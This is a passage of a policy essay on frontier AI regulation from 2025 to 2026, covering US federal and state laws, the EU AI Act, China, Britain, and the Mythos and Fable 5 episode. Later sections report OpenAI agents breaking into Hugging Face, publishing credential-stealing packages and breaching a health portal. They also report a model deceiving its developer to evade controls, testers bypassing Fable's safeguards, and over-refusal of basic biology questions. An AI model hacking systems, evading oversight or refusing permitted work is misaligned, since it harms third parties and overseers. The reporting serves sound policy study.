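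Vice President JD Vance was clearer in February, when he told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This was Andreessen's earlier argument about bootleggers.

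The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly supported open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, because start-ups and universities need them and because they could become global standards. The administration wanted the free models that the world built on to be American. The plan still called for a Commerce Department centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers.

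Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release it fine-tuned the larger one to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version fell short of the level it classes as high risk. SB 1047's rules on altered copies would have required something close to this test, but OpenAI ran it voluntarily. The model took about 2.1 million processor-hours to train and cost far too little for the bill to cover. A law would still have added something, because a less careful company can skip the test.

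Not every Republican agreed with the retreat. In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, to hand over material including the weights and training data. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have had to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options including nationalisation. The bill was much stricter than SB 1047, and Congress did not pass it.

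### DeepSeek and the argument from competition

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the same day Trump revoked Biden's order. Anyone could download the weights under a permissive licence. A week later DeepSeek's was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. In March OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state laws.

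Critics had already said that SB 1047 would let China take the lead (Fortune, 2024), but R1 made the argument hard to ignore. They argue that oversight slows the country that adopts it, and that China will either not adopt it or not slow down. They also argue that whoever leads in AI will decide how the world uses it, and that the world is safer if the leader is a democracy. They conclude that a country that restrains its own developers loses influence over the technology without becoming any safer. Each of these steps could be wrong even if the others are right.

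**Oversight costs time.** Some kinds do, and the amount depends on what has to wait. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's base model was close to American models seven to ten months older. Take the lower figure, and suppose China never slows. If the government holds every new model back from the public for a month of tests while the developer trains the next one, the lead in released models falls to

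7 − 1 = 6 months

and stays there. If instead each training run has to wait a month for approval, and each run depends on the one before, the lead after n generations is

7 − n months,

and is gone after seven. A licence to train could therefore be ruinous where a test before release is merely annoying. R1 itself is no evidence that American oversight had cost anything. When DeepSeek caught up, American developers faced a reporting duty and no requirement to wait for anyone.

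China already regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register many public chatbots and submit to a security assessment before launch, which is more than any American law required in 2025. These rules exist largely to protect the Communist Party from unwelcome answers, so they offer little reassurance about weapons. But they show that Chinese developers face constraints, and that a country can require approval before launch and still produce R1. The United States can also slow China without its consent. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. People who oppose slowing down because China will not do the same are right that nobody has a reliable way to verify a mutual slowdown. But a Chinese official can make the same argument about the United States, and if both governments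 accept it, neither will slow down however dangerous the technology becomes.

A lead over China can make AI development safer if the leading company uses the time for testing. A company seven months ahead could test a model for two months and still be first. A policy that forbids every delay in order to protect the lead would prevent this. Rivals can also copy the leader's work. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and spies who stole a model's weights would eliminate the lead at once. An accident in an American laboratory would be just as serious if the laboratory was ahead. A narrower argument for the lead is still serious: if a single model could give its owner a decisive military advantage, most Americans would rather their own government had it than China's.

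The argument can support either allowing or banning the open release of model weights. A ban would leave the world's developers to build on Chinese models, a concern raised in the Action Plan. But publishing the weights of the best American models gives Chinese laboratories immediate access to them. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how good the free Chinese models already are.

### Does it count against a mere report?

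In the arithmetic above, a notification duty adds no delay, because the developer files a form and carries on. The fear that reports will lead to permits does not depend on competition with China.

Competition with China is also a reason to want the report. A government that considers American weights a strategic asset should want to know which companies hold them and how well those companies protect them, and Biden's order had required companies to report both. The January rule was meant to keep the most advanced weights from going to the wrong countries, but officials would struggle to identify those weights without some form of reporting. Such reports should be short because they might leak, but that risk doesn't justify abandoning them.

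### Who may regulate: the fight over preemption

With no federal law in place, the states kept legislating, and the industry turned to *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Still, very few senators wanted to defend a rule that blocked state laws without replacing them.

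The case for one national rule is respectable. A model is the same in every state, and a developer that faces fifty definitions of a safety incident will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. Most of the estimated saving is therefore a growth forecast by an interested party, based on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and nobody independent has confirmed it. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them concern frontier training, so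 even a correct estimate of the total saving would not show how much a reporting duty for a handful of developers costs.

After losing in Congress, the administration tried to act alone. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point from the start, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the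 Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that a federal scheme preempts state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

The objection looks legally sound, but it may matter less politically than Butler would like, because Colorado gave in to pressure without a court ruling. The state had passed a broad AI act in 2024, mainly about automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. After Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices.

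Utah's case is closer to the dispute over frontier models. HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state within 15 days and, if they ran large chatbots that minors might use, publish a plan to protect children. The bill would have allowed whistleblowers to sue, but it did not require developers to get a licence. A House committee approved it unanimously. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it beyond repair. The bill died in the Senate.

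HB 286 would have required less than SB 1047, and much less than Hawley and Blumenthal wanted. Fear of permits can't explain the White House's opposition to it. The administration objected either to disclosure itself or to states requiring it, and its demand for a national standard suggests the latter. If so, the practical question is whether Congress will write a standard before the state laws are gone. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. A week later, Fiefia unseated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. A House bill introduced that July would still bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but it would at least impose federal ones instead.

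## 2025 and 2026: reporting duties that became law

Utah's bill died, but similar ones passed elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. A year later, California, New York and Illinois had also passed laws requiring it. Of these laws, only the European one requires developers to tell a government about a large training run, the measure people argued about in 2023. The American state laws require developers to explain how they manage risk and to report serious incidents.

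### When Europe expects a notice

The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 51 of the AI Act creates a class of models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm across the whole European market. The Act presumes that models above the 10^25 threshold belong to this class. The Commission can also add a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as test results and the number of users. It could have done this with DeepSeek's R1, whose base model fell below the threshold.

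Under the current text of the law, published by the European Commission as *Article 52*, developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters more because developers plan their training runs in advance, as recognised in Recital 112, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company that approves a big run in January and starts it in March cannot plausibly claim in March that it has just found out. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it does not include weights or training data.

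This duty has a gap because the Act covers models placed on the European market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, says it is uncertain whether the Act applies to models that are still in development or that a company uses only internally. A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has good reason to notify early, but one that plans to keep its best model for its own research might argue that it owes nobody a notice, even if that model is the most capable in the world.

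Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The testing includes deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) adds that the developer must test the model before first putting it on the market.

### Open models and the Code of Practice

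Articles 53 and 54 apply to every general-purpose model. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers outside Europe must also appoint a representative there. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the representative keeps the documents and deals with the authorities. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary. If an open model enters the systemic-risk class, it loses the exemption, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

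A duty to guard weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them. Signatories to the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that the Commission published in July 2025, therefore promise to protect a model's weights only until they publish them. They also need not protect a model weaker than one already available for download. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule exempted weaker models for much the same reason.

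The code is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that refuses still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way to prove that it does. The Commission has promised signatories "increased trust", so a company that refuses mostly loses goodwill.

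Kaplan had a point that the code goes further than the law. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI defends the broader reading, arguing that otherwise a model could break into other people's computers without anyone having to report it. That argument is persuasive as policy, but a court might still apply the Act's narrower definition to a company that never signed the code.

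Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with the powers described earlier, including fines and recall orders. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Three American states

Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish a safety plan explaining how it measures and limits catastrophic risk, and update the plan at least annually. Every three months it must also send the state's Office of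 Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

Smaller developers above the compute threshold have fewer duties. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also publish a report on each frontier model before deploying it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

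The law sets no safety standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could in principle publish a weak plan and still comply. If it breaks its plan or lies about it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

The quarterly summaries are the most original part of the law, since they give officials some information about models the public may never see. But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chose to make, so, as LawAI observes, it can limit what it reports to the state by doing fewer assessments.

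New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. In California, by contrast, a company's plan can go unexamined unless somebody complains.

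*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. This helps explain why these laws survived and why they have changed company behaviour so little.

### China and Britain

China has no compute threshold and does not require companies to report training runs to the government. Since August 2023, it has required a security assessment for public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, and the company files the results with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company builds a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, many of them political, and shows that the model refuses at least 95 percent of a sample. Officials can test the model themselves and can delay the filing. They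 had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

This works much like a licence, although officials call it a filing. It covers public services but not research or internal use, so a laboratory can train a very dangerous model without filing anything. The rule also fits open weights poorly, because a downloadable file is not obviously a service. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, but has so far not considered the risk great enough.

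British law does not require frontier AI developers to notify the government or file documents with it. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer terms. By December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement, so British officials may know more about some models than Californian officials do, although no law entitles them to that information.

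| Regime | Trigger | Moment of notice | Recipient | Power to halt | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Two weeks after the developer reaches the threshold or knows it will; serious incidents without undue delay | European Commission | Yes, by ordering restriction, withdrawal or recall | Lighter duties, but not for models with systemic risk |
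| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | None for training; incidents within 15 days; internal-use summaries every three months | Office of Emergency Services | No | Same duties as closed models |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Registration of the company; incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No | Same duties as closed models |
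| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier models of developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Incident reports; yearly audits from 2028 | State authorities | No | Same duties as closed models |
| China, rules of 2023 | Public services that can influence opinion | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, by refusing the filing | No specific rule; officials could intervene |
| Britain | None | None | None by law | No | No rule |

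### One model under three laws

Imagine a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue. On 1 February 2027 it commits itself to training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it intends to publish the weights for anyone in Europe or America. The run starts on 1 March and lasts 100 days at a steady speed, so the company performs

(2 × 10^26) ÷ 100 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP per day.

The model passes the European threshold after 5 days and the American one after 50. Because the company knew on 1 February that the model would pass both, its notice to the European Commission is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. Even if the company could claim not to have known until the model crossed the European threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by day 19, with four-fifths of the run still ahead.

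Nothing is due in California on any of these dates. The safety plan on the company's website describes how the company handles models in general and need not mention this one. If employees start using the model in June and the company assesses the catastrophic risk of that use, it sends the state a summary with its next quarterly report. New York officials know from the registration that the company exists and who is responsible for it, but only officials in Brussels learn of the training run before it begins.

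In July the company is ready to publish the model's weights. The model is twenty times over the European threshold, so its openness does not exempt the company from the European rules. The company must already have tested the model, reduced the risks and written the documentation. California requires a public report with details of the model and the results of the company's risk assessments. The company then uploads the weights, which requires no permission from any of the three governments.

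A week later, someone removes the model's refusals and posts the altered copy. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, which in this case is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so this person has none of those duties. The Commission could order the company to withdraw the original, but the copies would remain.

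If the company were a start-up with $50 million in revenue, California would not require the safety plan or the quarterly summaries, but it would still require the launch report and incident reports. The European notice would be the same.

### The first test: a break-in nobody had to report

California's law had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned of the break-in from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

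According to LawAI, SB 53 requires companies to report four kinds of incident. Loss of control over a model and theft of a model's weights are each reportable only if they cause death or injury. The third kind is a catastrophe with some 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a company can always dispute. It was also uncertain whether the law covered the model chiefly responsible for the break-in, since SB 53 applies only to incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 operations and OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. In a separate commentary, LawAI found it "far from clear" that the break-in was reportable under the New York or Illinois laws either.

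SB 1047 might have done better, because it counted a model acting on its own as an incident whenever this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks Newsom should have signed it. But under that bill too, lawyers could have disputed whether a model's actions "demonstrably" raised the risk.

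OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission, but it is doubtful that the AI Act required it to. Nobody died, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under European law, and lawyers usually take "property" in the Act's definition of a serious incident to mean physical objects. However, OpenAI had signed the code, which has a broader definition, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during the incident. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. If it had been the only model involved, the company could have argued that the Act did not apply.

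OpenAI evidently did not always read the duty so broadly. In May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not notify the Commission. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. So far the European duty seems to have worked when the company was already inclined to comply.

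LawAI proposes amending the Californian law to list events that a developer must report even if nobody is hurt, such as a model evading its developer's controls or attacking computers on its own. This is better than lowering the casualty figure. An engineer can tell within hours that a model has left its test environment, but nobody can say with confidence how much this raised the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI would also attach the duty to the developer instead of the model, so that a company would still have to report incidents involving a dangerous model that cost little to train.

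### Notices nobody can read

Outsiders will find these systems hard to judge because most of what companies file is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law (bill text on the law firm Sidley's website), an exemption that CalMatters (2025) criticised. The state must publish an anonymous yearly summary, but the first is not due until 2027. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would show the models officials know about but not what the developers told them.

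There has been little enforcement so far. The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, the month its powers began. A request does not commit the Commission to further action or mean that the developer has done anything wrong, but the Commission can now fine a company that gives a false answer.

The maximum penalty is far higher in Europe than in California. A company that takes in €20 billion a year could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or €600 million, in Europe. In California it would risk $1 million per violation, which is less than it takes in every half hour. A fine of that size will not change what a large developer does, although a lawsuit showing that it lied about its safety plan might.

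The complaints about cost are stronger than the evidence for them. Megan Stokes of CCIA, the technology trade group, warned in CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* that conflicting state laws would be costly and hurt start-ups. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes examples of such conflicts that the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave in December. They concerned age checks for children and differing definitions of AI products. These complaints are reasonable, but they are about laws other than the frontier laws of California and New York. Those two laws use the same compute threshold and revenue figure, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the most expensive duties.

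Under a clause reprinted by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting scheme in place of the state's own if the federal rules are at least as strict. The reports don't have to go to California. If Congress passes such a scheme, a developer might file once instead of several times. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects that until then, many companies will follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would create something close to a national rule without an act of Congress.

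Losing access to models would be a more serious drawback. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) starts from the fact that companies have sometimes released models late in Europe and Britain, or not at all. Opponents of the AI Act could cite the European delays, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so at least some of its delays must have another cause, perhaps privacy rules or the size of the market.

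### Which predictions can already be checked

Critics who called the Californian law toothless have been the most accurate so far. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Eight months later, the state depended on OpenAI's own announcement of the break-in. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company was asking for a stricter version. Some will see OpenAI as a bootlegger, to use Andreessen's comparison, since a large company can bear rules that burden its rivals. But the request came a month after the break-in, as Fortune (2026) noted, and by then OpenAI had learned from damaging experience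 what the law failed to cover.

The prediction that disclosure rules would cripple American developers has not come true. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing stronger models under SB 53 throughout 2026, and in October both sent California proposals for more oversight, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). This is good evidence about the burden of a light law, but not of a heavy one. Even some free-market advocates have accepted a light law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

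Supporters had promised that disclosure would produce evidence for better laws. *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, still makes that case. It argues that acting early may entrench bad rules while acting late may leave people exposed, and it presents SB 53 as a way to learn while waiting. Under the law, governments trust companies to manage their risks and show their evidence, and then check. The most useful lesson from SB 53 so far came from an incident the law missed, and Singer and colleagues concede that California still needs more information about serious incidents and a stronger system for assessing models.

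The report's list of contributors also illustrates how few people know this field. Since working on it, one contributor has joined the California emergency office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but the same small group now moves between government agencies and the industry, and Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 about agencies that depend on the industry for expertise.

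Auditing poses a similar problem, which Illinois will have to address by 2028. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. An evaluator who fails a client may not get another contract. Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from a common, state-managed fund. This would remove the most direct pressure on them, provided that companies cannot choose their evaluator.

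Opponents also predicted that reporting would lead to control, and California has given them their best evidence yet. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that would let the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training and order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, whose 2023 registry proposal described registration as a foundation for later licences, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations. These are only recommendations, and they would not require a permit for every model. Officials asked for more power because of a series of break-ins that the reporting law had not covered, not because of the reports filed under it.

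## April to August 2026: voluntary testing and an order that took models offline

At the start of 2026, no federal rule required an American company to show the government a frontier model before selling it. The government's role began to change with a model that its developer decided not to sell. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and OpenAI had limited a launch at the administration's request.

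### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human help. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

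Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before someone less careful had a similar model. By June, about 200 firms were using it, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

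This was a staged release, like GPT-2's in 2019, but it rested on better evidence. Anthropic picked the examples and benefits when its models sound formidable. Still, the people who maintain OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux received reports of specific flaws and patched them, whereas OpenAI could only describe what might go wrong. Simon Willison, a programmer who does not work for Anthropic, supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The arrangement also came close to the two-tier access that Jeremy Howard had warned of in 2023. Anthropic would answer that defenders get no head start if attackers receive the model on the same day.

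The results alarmed an administration that had spent a year loosening the rules. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) says the administration sped up its work on AI security after Anthropic's April warning. In early May, reports said that Mythos had prompted the White House to consider mandatory review of models before release. A day later, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so all five leading American developers now offered early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

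### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, and the White House had already invited AI executives to the signing, but he called it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had phoned him. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the abandoned draft as nearly identical to the order Trump signed on 2 June. The main difference was how long the government could have a model. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the final text set the limit at 30.

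The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to do two things. The first was to create a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and protects military networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could

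- ask whether a model under development is covered,
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and
- choose those partners together with the government.

Biden's order used a public compute threshold. Trump's relies on what a model can do, so it can cover efficient models like DeepSeek's R1 that a compute threshold could miss. But the test is secret, so developers have to ask whether their models are covered, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

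The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which comes before its public release, though news reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. If the partners then try the model for two months, the government could first see it three months before the public does. The order does not require companies to report training runs.

Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This only prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export control. It also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

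### Three days on sale, nineteen days off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5 for its security partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has extra *classifiers*, filters that pass risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the team at Britain's AI Security Institute that attacks models to test them, posted that his testers had got past the safeguards within hours for single questions and, with two more days, sometimes for multi-step tasks. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the institute as claiming "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for all types of request.

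The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred the company from giving access to either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by midnight. Its older models stayed available.

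According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials explained only verbally that they knew of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, who had used the bypass to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

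Anthropic argued in its defence that the marginal risk was small. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. One of them, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese developer that the Commerce Department cannot give orders to. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, the public has not seen the report it was testing, and the British finding sounds more serious than Amazon's. Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's claim to be making progress towards one.

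Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return (InfoQ, 2026). Over the next two weeks, Anthropic sent a co-founder, Tom Brown, to meet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept his distance, which people close to the talks told Bloomberg reduced friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to "certain trusted partners". It was the first version to come back, though only for a small group defending networks and infrastructure. On the same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July.

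Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a review of "diversion risks" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for the tests. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, and some soon complained that it refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

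Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is unclear what danger the shutdown removed.

### A licence for two named models

When the government issued the order, it did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to cut off every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

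Journalists and lawyers later obtained the letter's text. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* confirms that it was an "is informed" letter, signed by Lutnick, and cites a provision on emerging and foundational technologies. Just Security had expected a claim about weapons of mass destruction, but the provision HEAL names lets the department impose interim controls on a new technology, which is easier to justify. Most of what is publicly known about the evidence behind the letter still comes from Anthropic, the company it was used against.

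It is less clear that using a chatbot is an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export, which is how the letter could apply to Anthropic's own staff. But a Fable customer in London receives only answers, often from a server in the United States, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that export law assumes something moves from one jurisdiction to another. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the department could have controlled the answers instead, since users do receive those, but notes that the letter named the models themselves and that the department itself does not count potential access alone as a release.

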